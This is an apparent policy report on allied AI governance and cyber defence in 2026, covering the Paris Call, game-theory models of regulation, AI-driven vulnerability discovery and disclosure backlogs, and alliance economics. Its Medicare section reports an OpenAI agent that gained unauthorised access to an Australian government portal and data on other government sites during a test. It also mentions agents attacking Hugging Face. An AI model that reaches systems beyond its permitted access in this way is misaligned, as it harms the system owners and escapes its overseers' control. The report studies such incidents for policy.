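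US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc does not explain the American decision, but the Trump administration may not have welcomed the "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" that the signatories agreed was needed. The EU's institutions were also absent. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the French presidency's list of participants, which includes the UN and the OECD but nobody from the European Commission. The Commission is the only body among the allies that can fine a developer 3% of its turnover.

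The promises vary in strength. Developers make a fairly firm commitment to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but this does not cover copies that others have downloaded. They commit to outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments "recognize the need" for clear rules on who pays when a model causes large-scale damage across a border, and they will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

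The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A developer that sells in the EU must therefore do much more to keep this promise than one that operates only in Canada. Japan seems content with this difference. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

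CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says that the Paris Call has no enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes the absence of shared risk limits. Libnanews adds that the French presidency's announcement contains no timetable or sanctions. These criticisms are accurate. The presidency calls it the first declaration to unite companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, which overstates its novelty, since 16 companies made commitments in Seoul. A better defence is that regulators and journalists can hold a company to a specific public promise. For example, they can find out whether OpenAI has a shutdown mechanism, but it would be much harder to show that a company had failed to support evaluation "where appropriate".

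### Four ways to build a common rule

A *common minimum* is a limit that members may tighten but not relax. Governments first describe what they will not allow, such as the release of a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each then writes the ban into its own law, which its regulator and courts enforce. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on such "red lines" by the end of 2026. A year later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow bans that everyone can support, using biological weapons as his example.

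A common minimum standard is hard to set when governments disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose one government accepts up to €50 million of expected harm a year from a model, and another accepts up to €200 million. A common limit of €200 million would not change any decision they make today, though it would stop the second government from becoming laxer. A limit of €150 million would make the second government restrict some models it now accepts, so it would probably want something in return. A common minimum is therefore most practical for dangers that every government already finds intolerable. Cyber risk is rarely so clear, because a model that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find them.

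*Mutual recognition* means that one government accepts another's test result as if it were its own. The two governments' institutes agree on a method, inspect each other's work and run some tests together. A developer then needs to take the test only once, and each government compares the result with its own risk limit. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories. American officials assessed each EU country's inspectors and had accepted them all by July 2019. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

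Recognition prevents contradictory verdicts, but it removes a second chance to catch a mistake. In the earlier example, an institute that ran a dangerous model only ten times had a 17% chance of clearing it by accident. If both governments rely on that result, there is a 17% chance that neither restricts the model. If each runs its own ten tests, the chance that both clear it is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%. Governments that adopt recognition should spend some of the money they save on more runs, since 100 runs would cut the risk of wrongly clearing the model to below 2%. The Paris signatories' standard format for test results would help with the method, but it does not commit any of them to accept another's findings.

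A *shared trigger for consultation* leaves every decision with national governments and commits them only to talk. Members agree on a list of events, such as a model's first success in a test against active defences. The institute that observes one tells the others through a secure channel within, say, 48 hours. Officials meet by a fixed deadline, compare evidence and state what they intend to do. NATO has had a similar rule since 1949. Under Article 4 of its treaty, members consult when one of them believes its security is under threat, but they need not act afterwards.

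This is a smaller version of the institution the Call proposes, and allies could start it without a new UN body. Because the duty is light, they could set a low threshold and accept some unnecessary meetings. But consultation changes nothing if the developer releases the model while officials are still talking, so members would need power under their own laws, or the developer's agreement, to hold the release for a few days. Releasing a hosted model during the talks would rarely be a crisis, since the developer can still withdraw it, but for an open-weight model, the time before release could be the only useful time to act.

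*Access conditional on compliance* is the only one of the four designs with a built-in penalty. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Lawfare, sets out a developed version in which states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would not otherwise get them. They would also coordinate on measures such as export controls on AI chips and cloud computing, so that outsiders could not undercut them. A government that ignored the rules would lose access to the chips and data centres it needs to develop frontier models.

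To work fairly, such a scheme would need a published standard, someone other than the supplier to judge compliance, a warning period and a clear way to regain access. Allies would do well to begin by withholding chips for new data centres, which would put pressure on a lax government without making anyone's existing network less safe. Withholding a defensive model would leave the country's hospitals exposed, and attackers could use insecure machines there as a route into other countries.

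### Why laxity pays, and when withholding access changes that

A simple game shows why governments might need a penalty. Two governments each choose to be strict, restricting models above an agreed limit, or lax, allowing them. The numbers are invented points that combine safety with commercial gain, and the first in each pair goes to government A.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
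| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 points by being strict and 4 by being lax, because developers move to A while B's restraint still gives A some protection. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up lax with 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

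Now let the other allies withhold access worth 2 points from any government that is lax.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B is strict, A now gets 3 by being strict and 2 by being lax, and if B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and −1 by being lax. A therefore does better by being strict in both cases. The same is true for B, so both governments choose to be strict and each gets 3. The access has to be worth more than 1 point because, without it, a government gains 1 point by being lax, whichever the other chooses.

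Governments that meet repeatedly may not need the penalty. Suppose each promises to be strict until the other is lax, and to be lax from then on. A government that turns lax gains 1 point that year and loses 2 in every later year, so strictness is the better choice if the government values next year's points at least a third as much as this year's. This is encouraging for allies that have worked together since 1949, but it depends on ministers thinking beyond the next election and noticing when the other side has been lax.

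### Testing the assumptions

The penalty works only if allies can detect a breach. If they notice laxity just 40% of the time, a lax government expects to lose 0.8 points instead of 2. Against a strict partner, it then gets 3.2 points, more than the 3 it would get for being strict. The penalty changes that government's choice only if allies detect laxity more than half the time.

Some breaches are easy to notice. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, and outside institutes can often test it. It is much harder to see how a company uses a model internally, whether a regulator read a safety report before filing it, or whether a government privately waived its own rule. The US review framework was still unpublished in September 2026, so an ally could not have judged whether Washington was following it. For breaches that are hard to see, common reports and outside inspection would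 help more than a larger penalty.

Access also has to be reliable for those who comply. If *q* is the chance that a lax government loses access and *s* the chance that a strict one loses it anyway, strictness pays only when

2 × (*q* − *s*) > 1,

or when the gap between the two chances is more than one half. With *q* at 90% and *s* at 50%, a strict government with a strict partner expects 2 points and a lax one 2.2, so laxity wins again.

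The US export-control order of June 2026 cut off both the EU, which has the strictest rules of any ally, and Australia, which has no special rules for frontier models. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), allies will have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. An ally that expects this has little reason to change its laws in return for access.

Unreliable access also shrinks the penalty over time. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that broad or unpredictable restrictions may push allies to build their own capacity. If a European or open-weight model reduced the value of American access from 2 points to 0.8, laxity would be more attractive even with perfect detection and perfect reliability.

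The game also leaves out China. If a Chinese developer released a comparable model for anyone to download, two strict allies would still give something up through their restraint but gain less safety from it. If this cut their reward from 3 points to 1.5, a government would do better by being lax, since it would still have 2 points after losing access. The third commitment in Chips for Peace addresses this problem, though export controls have so far slowed but not stopped Chinese developers.

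The most troublesome assumption is that the main supplier accepts the same rule. The United States controls most of the access, and its allies cannot withhold American models from Americans. If the penalty applies only to the ally, the points are:

| | Ally is strict | Ally is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **US is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, −1 |

Whatever the other does, the ally does better by being strict and the United States does better by being lax. The United States therefore gets 4 points and the ally gets 0, compared with the 1 the ally would have had without any agreement. Because a one-sided scheme can leave an ally worse off than no scheme, an ally should not agree to conditional access unless something also restrains the supplier.

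American restraint currently depends mostly on goodwill. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and reports to an independent board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes these commitments as voluntary and not much stronger than what the companies had already promised, though the document acknowledges that laws might follow. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the US government also lacks a trusted, standard process for assessing a model's security risks and choosing a proportionate remedy. Without one, allies cannot know whether an American decision to release or withhold a model follows a rule.

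Congress could supply the missing restraint. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and add the risk from AI systems that build more powerful successors. The paper also reports new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. California may matter more to allies than its size suggests, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. The state could hold these developers to stricter rules even if the federal government did nothing, but it could not stop the Commerce Department from cutting off foreign customers.

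Allies could also penalize the United States for being lax. The EU can keep a model off its market, and the Netherlands controls exports of the machines that make advanced chips. In the game, such a measure would need to lower Washington's payoff by more than 1 point. It would hurt European customers too, and Washington could retaliate by withholding more access, so the threat is credible only for a serious breach. Mutual recognition and a duty to consult do not depend on this threat, so allies could start both with the United States now and leave conditional access until American law contains a limit they can check.

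## How warnings, software flaws and fixes are shared

Allied governments have warned each other about software flaws for decades, and they can do so without agreeing on when an AI model is too dangerous to release. But in 2026, AI models find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Most of those people work for software companies or maintain free software as volunteers, and no alliance can order them to work faster.

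A flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that billions of devices use, illustrates the steps from discovery to repair. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview worked out how to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used this to set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The programmers who maintain the library have since fixed the flaw. But a router with the old code stays vulnerable until its manufacturer builds the fix into an update and the owner installs it.

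| Step | Who acts | How allies pass information on | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, companies and attackers, often with AI | Rarely, because finders usually tell only the software's maker | Few people examine little-used software |
| Checking | Security firms and maintainers | Rarely | Too few skilled people |
| Private report | The finder, sometimes through a national cyber agency | National response teams contact makers in each other's countries | Overloaded maintainers, leaks |
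| Repair | Maintainers | Hardly at all | Too few maintainers |
| Publication | The software's maker and the common catalogue of flaws | Five Eyes advice, EU response networks, NATO | Too many entries to analyse |
| Installation | Every organisation that uses the software | Lists of flaws under attack | Testing, old equipment |

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers repaired

When a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a report that the maintainers can use. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to do this for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic's May figures below cover only flaws that the model rated as serious, whereas the November figures cover all flaws, so the two columns can't be compared to show a trend.

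| Open-source software | Serious flaws, 22 May 2026 | All flaws, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 75 | 629 |

The November counts come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). By then the security firms had checked about one candidate in six, and maintainers had repaired about one reported flaw in eight. The repair rate is low partly because many of the reports were recent. Also, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check, so some describe flaws that do not exist.

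By May, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic gave examples of fixes but not the total number. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is much less impressed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger where Anthropic lists its findings, up from VulnCheck's count of 202 in September. The dashboard's total of 629 may be higher because the ledger omits many details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94% of the checked findings were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers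 do not intend to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reports were duplicates.

False reports take up the time of the people who fix flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed only six, all minor. cURL is a single project that researchers had already searched thoroughly, so other maintainers may find the reports more useful.

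The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details. The company cannot publicly describe unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, but an allied cyber agency could check a sample in confidence. Even by Anthropic's own figures, far fewer flaws have been repaired than found.

### Why more discovery can lengthen the queue

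Sharing discoveries of software flaws shortens exposure only if repairs speed up too. Suppose that 1,000 confirmed flaws arrive each month and maintainers repair 300, so the backlog grows by 8,400 in a year. If allies pool their efforts and confirm 1,500 flaws a month while repairs stay at 300, the backlog grows by 14,400. If they instead keep confirming 1,000 a month and pay for enough help to double repairs to 600, it grows by 4,800.

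A backlog of this size soon runs into a deadline. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and allows time for a fix before making it public. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. If maintainers deal with reports in order of arrival, a flaw that arrives *t* months after the backlog begins has to wait

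700*t* / 300 months.

The wait passes three months when *t* is about 1.3. So within six weeks, nobody will be able to deal with some new reports before the details are due to be published. Finders must then either publish a flaw that has no fix or leave users unaware of it. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down.

The example assumes that every flaw matters equally, which is too pessimistic. If only 100 of the 1,000 new flaws are serious, maintainers can repair those first and keep up, so extra searching helps. But they need reliable ratings to know which flaws are serious. Of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious and that people had checked by May, 62% were both real and serious.

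A flaw in a private queue also does no harm until an attacker finds it or someone leaks it. The 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, have seen several cases in which a second researcher found a flaw that AI had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. A week later, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that news of a serious flaw in Java had leaked before its planned publication. Oracle and the other Java developers released their fixes the same day. The research firm involved had also suffered a leak about the programming language PHP in October.

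The risk of leaks is a reason not to give dozens of governments early notice of every unrepaired flaw. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because their intelligence agencies use such flaws for spying, and few allies would expect a Five Eyes agency to tell them about every flaw it knows. The NSA reportedly kept a Windows flaw to itself for more than five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack code in April, and NotPetya's creators used that code in June.

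Repairs are faster when companies can fix their own code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. The company behind the Ubuntu operating system now lets paying customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This saves time but could introduce new faults. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the fixes installed. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays for work on open-source software used worldwide, and a similar joint allied fund would probably do more for defence at present than another programme to find flaws.

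### From publication to installation

A publicly known flaw normally has a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so a Japanese bank and its German supplier can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Hackaday reports that about 95,000 numbers had been issued in 2026 by mid-November. Only around 200 of those flaws were on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's public list of flaws that attackers are known to use. For a hospital with three IT staff, this short list is far more useful than the full catalogue.

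The catalogue entry contains little information about which products are at risk or how badly. The US standards agency NIST adds these details in its National Vulnerability Database but can no longer keep up. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains that NIST now prioritises flaws under attack, software that the US government uses and software it classes as critical. A flaw in a Portuguese hospital-records program may therefore get a number but not be analysed promptly, and Portugal's cyber agency would have to analyse it instead.

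Several allied bodies pass on warnings at this stage. The Five Eyes agencies publish joint advice. In the EU, national computer-security response teams exchange technical details through the CSIRTs Network, and EU-CyCLONe links the officials who manage large cyber crises. NATO members share signs of malicious software through an alliance platform, and since 2023 they have also been able to offer remote help to a member under attack. None of these bodies can install a fix on a company's computers.

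The exposure window opens as soon as attackers can exploit a flaw, which may be before a fix exists. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual servers, for more than two months before the maker, Broadcom, released a fix. If the fix came 70 days after the attacks began and a company took another 10 days to install it, the company was exposed for 80 days. Earlier detection and a shared warning could have shortened that exposure by much more than the 10 days saved by installing the fix immediately.

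In other cases, attackers learn about a flaw from the fix, by comparing the old code with the new. Google found at least one operation in which AI turns a newly released fix into a working attack without human help. If the AI needs a day and the company again takes 10 days to install the fix, the company is exposed for nine days. Installing the fix on the first day would prevent that exposure.

Organisations have good reasons not to install every fix on the first day. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 fixes in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and one of its April updates could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly. A hospital that tests an update first protects its patients from that kind of failure. The Java fix was also difficult to install because administrators had to replace every copy of Java, including copies inside packaged applications that ordinary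 scanning tools miss. Governments can set deadlines for their own offices, as the US did in November when it gave federal agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw, but such an order does not bind an American or Belgian power company.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

The heads of the six Five Eyes cyber agencies addressed their 22 June warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), to company boards and executives. They predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they write. They give no data for this timeline, but events have supported it. Within three months, OpenAI had placed a model at its highest level of cyber risk.

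The agencies recommend that organisations disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside, install fixes faster, deal with old systems that no longer receive updates, tighten control over who can use important systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies admit that none of this is new. Most of these steps would have limited the damage from NotPetya, which spread between machines inside company networks. Disconnecting systems is perhaps the most valuable step now, because it protects an organisation even from flaws that nobody has reported.

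The advice sets no threshold for AI ability, which made it easier for five governments with different AI policies to sign and lets a government follow it whatever its risk limit. The agencies call on software makers to build more secure products but offer no money or staff to the maintainers who have to write the fixes.

### The Medicare incident

Governments also need to know when an AI system has broken into a network, even if nobody intended it to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

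Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The breach went unnoticed until OpenAI reviewed its old test runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia |
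| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Australian staff read OpenAI's email, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline |

OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it a day and a half later. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's member of the Five Eyes partnership, heard about the breach on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. OpenAI could have reached the right people sooner by contacting the Signals Directorate directly.

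A rule that required notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 26 of the 88 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which is a good reason to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

Probably no law required OpenAI to tell Australia. Australia's critical infrastructure rules require operators to report attacks on their own systems. Its privacy law requires notice of serious breaches of personal information, but OpenAI's agent apparently did not see any personal information. California's reporting duty covers only critical safety incidents, and those reports go to the state. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that OpenAI might not even have been legally required to disclose its agents' much larger attack on the US company Hugging Face in July.

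It is unclear whether the breach itself was illegal. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, and in September its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the case raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled summary of news reports, states that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Neither point is a court finding that the breach was legal.

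OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised and promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. Kwon said the company had delayed its warning because it wanted more facts, and had learned that a partial warning is better than a late one. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

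The committee also learned that the problem extended beyond Medicare. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of unintended actions by its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome compulsory reporting. Anthropic had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems by its own models and found none.

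On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government plans to create an AI safety regulator, a year after it decided to rely mainly on existing laws. The review asks officials to consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time, but *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the review creates no duty to report and sets no start date. Legislation is due in 2027.

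A deadline will also need enforcement. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 personal data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator. The agency took at least 50 days to report 117 of them, although the law allows 30 days to assess a suspected breach.

A national law would still leave each ally to make its own arrangements with developers abroad. The Paris Call's signatories have promised only to explore a joint mechanism for incidents. A simpler start would be to list one contact point in each allied country, open day and night, and have every developer agree to notify it when the developer's agent breaks into a system there.

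### Whose law and money the sharing depends on

The CVE catalogue is used worldwide, but the US government pays for its central work through a contract with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to run out. The US cyber agency extended it for 11 months at the last moment. The catalogue was still issuing numbers in November 2026, after that extension had ended, but its allied users have no guarantee of funding beyond what the US government chooses to provide.

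The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European vulnerability database in May 2025. It gives Europe a partial fallback if the American CVE catalogue closes, and it lists CVE numbers so users can match entries between the two. If the American catalogue closed and several countries started their own numbering, one flaw might have three different numbers, and customers might not know that a supplier's fix covered all three. Allies could avoid this by sharing the cost of the existing catalogue, though the US would then have to share control of it.

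Much of the information about current attacks comes from American companies, and allied governments often receive it second-hand through a US agency. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects these companies from certain lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with each other or with US authorities, and from antitrust action when they share them with each other. The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few weeks, then extended it again in early 2026 until 30 September 2026. The protection needed another renewal to continue after that date, so companies have to check whether it is in force before relying on it. Without it, they can still share information, but their lawyers are likely to make them slower and more selective.

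The EU relies on legal duties instead. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks and fuller details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, and the team normally forwards them to other EU countries where the product is on sale. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security. The act's wider rules on secure design do not apply until December 2027.

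The duty applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and it would probably cover a case like the vCenter attacks as soon as the maker learned of them. It does not cover most of Glasswing's findings, because nobody is known to be exploiting them. Before the act passed, some security experts objected that governments would collect details of unrepaired flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse or thieves could steal. The final text lets a response team delay forwarding a report for good security reasons, which reduces the risk of a leak but slows the warning.

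The act does not require EU teams to forward these reports to the British, Japanese or US governments. Officials in Britain or Japan may therefore first hear of an attack through an informal contact, even though hospitals there use the same software as hospitals in France.

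## Whether joint arrangements reduce successful attacks

Allied governments share warnings because they reasonably expect this to make attackers succeed less often. But economists have found several ways an alliance can share a great deal and still have weak defences. Official audits of sharing have mostly counted messages and checked procedures, so they provide little evidence of how many attacks failed.

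### Why allies pay for too little shared defence

The theory began with military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats an alliance's defence as a public good, which benefits members whether or not they paid for it. Each government weighs the cost of its contribution against its own benefit and ignores its allies' gains, so together they buy too little defence.

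Repairs to shared software fit this model well. Suppose that €1 million of work on a free encryption library would save one ally €0.8 million in expected damage and a smaller ally €0.5 million. Neither will pay for the work alone, although together they would save €1.3 million. Olson and Zeckhauser propose dividing the cost of each extra contribution in proportion to the benefits. The larger ally would then pay about €0.62 million and the smaller one €0.38 million, and each would pay less than it saves.

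The model also predicts that large members will carry more than their share. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 NATO members, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence, where 1 would mean that a larger economy always spent a larger share. Portugal, the main exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

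Portugal's case matters for cyber defence because spending for selfish reasons can also help the alliance. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later models of such "joint products". A hospital that installs a fix mainly protects itself but also helps its partners, so it has a good reason to act without any agreement. The shortage of effort should be worst for work that benefits everyone about equally, such as repairing free software or running the common catalogue of flaws. This fits the record so far, in which volunteers have done much of the repair work and the US government has paid for the core of the catalogue.

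### Total effort, best effort and the weakest member

Allies' joint success does not always depend on the sum of their contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes goods that depend on everyone's total effort from those that depend only on the largest contribution or only on the smallest.

Finding flaws depends mostly on total effort, because a second team will usually find some that the first missed. Repairing a widely used browser depends on the best effort, because one good fix protects every ally and poorer fixes add nothing. One thorough test of a new AI model likewise serves every ally, provided the institute that ran it shares the result. Secrecy depends on the weakest member, so if ten governments know about an unrepaired flaw, the most careless of them determines how safe the secret is.

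Hirshleifer shows that the shortage tends to be milder when the smallest contribution decides the outcome, because nobody can rely on others to make up for a low contribution. It tends to be worse when only the largest contribution counts, because everyone can wait for someone else to make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions by having participants contribute one after another, and the results strongly matched them.

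In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applies these ideas to computer systems. He concludes that when reliability depends on total effort, the participant with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. When it depends on the weakest effort, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everybody. Adding members therefore tends to make a system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. This is an argument for having many allied governments look for attacks but only a few hold details of unrepaired flaws.

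Varian also finds that strict liability does not generally produce the right level of effort when the weakest effort decides the outcome. Under strict liability, a participant pays for the harm from a failure whether or not it was careful. A better rule sets a standard of care and makes participants pay only if they fall below it. Allies could set a similar standard with a common deadline for installing urgent fixes, and each member would then also know what the others expect of it.

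His simplest model of an attacker helps to explain why access to AI matters. Each side divides the cost of a unit of effort by the value of what it stands to gain or keep. Suppose a defender pays €1 per unit to protect something worth €10, a ratio of 0.1, and an attacker pays €1 per unit for a prize of €4, a ratio of 0.25. The attacker gives up because the defender's ratio is lower. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to €0.25, the attacker's ratio falls to about 0.06 and the defender has to commit all its resources. If AI also halves the defender's cost, the defender's ratio falls to 0.05 and the attacker gives up again. Real criminals are less predictable than the model, but the result depends on whether AI lowers defenders' costs as well as attackers', which was the complaint of the allies who lost access in June.

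### Helping the weakest ally

Suppose that three allies rely on the same supplier, and that an attacker who breaks into any one of them can reach the supplier and through it the other two. Two allies each have a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. The third has a 30% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70) = 36.8%.

The allies have money for one improvement:

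| Improvement | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| Cut one strong ally's chance from 5% to 1% | 34.2% |
| Cut one strong ally's chance from 5% to zero | 33.5% |
| Cut the weak ally's chance from 30% to 15% | 23.3% |

Halving the weak country's risk would help the allies more than four times as much as even a perfect defence in one strong country. This is partly because the weak country has more room to improve. Each percentage point cut from its risk is also worth about a third more, because a strong ally's improvement often makes no difference when the attacker gets in through the weak country that year anyway.

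If any breach costs each ally €100 million, halving the weak ally's risk saves each of them about €13.5 million a year, or €40.6 million together. A €25 million programme would therefore save the three allies more than it costs, but the weak ally would lose money if it paid alone. It is in the strong allies' interest to contribute, though their ministers may find it hard to justify spending cyber security money on another country's water companies.

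Breaches are rarely independent in practice, because allies use much of the same software. In the extreme case, attackers break into the strong allies only when they have also broken into the weak one. The chance that at least one ally is breached is then the weak ally's own chance, 30%, and further improvements in the strong countries don't reduce it. If the weak ally's chance falls to 15%, so does the overall chance. Shared software therefore strengthens the argument for helping the weakest ally, unless the help consists only of selling it more of the same software.

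### When shared warnings replace spending

An organisation that receives good warnings from others may spend less on its own security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows when this leaves the organisation better or worse protected.

In their simplest case, a partner's spending is a direct substitute for one's own. Suppose that two companies would each spend €100,000 a year on security if they worked alone, and that sharing gives each of them a quarter of the benefit of the other's spending. Each company then needs to spend only *x*, where

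*x* + 0.25*x* = €100,000,

so *x* is €80,000. Both save €20,000, and attackers succeed exactly as often as before. This is a real benefit, but a study that counted only breaches would conclude that sharing had failed.

In other cases the level of security changes. Under one of their formulas, assuming a loss of 100 units and one unit of shared effort, the chance of a breach falls from 10% to about 7%, even though the company cuts its own spending by a third. Under another formula with the same figures, the company cuts its spending by only 8%, but the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. A falling security budget is therefore poor evidence that sharing has weakened an organisation. The effect on security depends on how well the partner's information can replace the work that the organisation stops doing.

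The company's total costs, including expected losses from breaches, fall in both cases, but these costs don't include harm to anyone else. If a hospital saves money on monitoring and its patients bear most of the harm from an attack, a slightly higher chance of a breach could be bad for the public. Governments that share more warnings with hospitals should probably also stop them from cutting their own defences too far.

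Gordon and colleagues also find that companies left to choose will share nothing. If one company shares more, its partner spends less and has less to offer in return. Real companies share more, perhaps because they deal with each other repeatedly and because some information is easy to pass on. The US law that shields them from certain lawsuits encourages sharing but does not pay them for it. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the law now runs to 11 December 2026, and a bill that the House has passed would extend it until 2035.

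### What the US audits count

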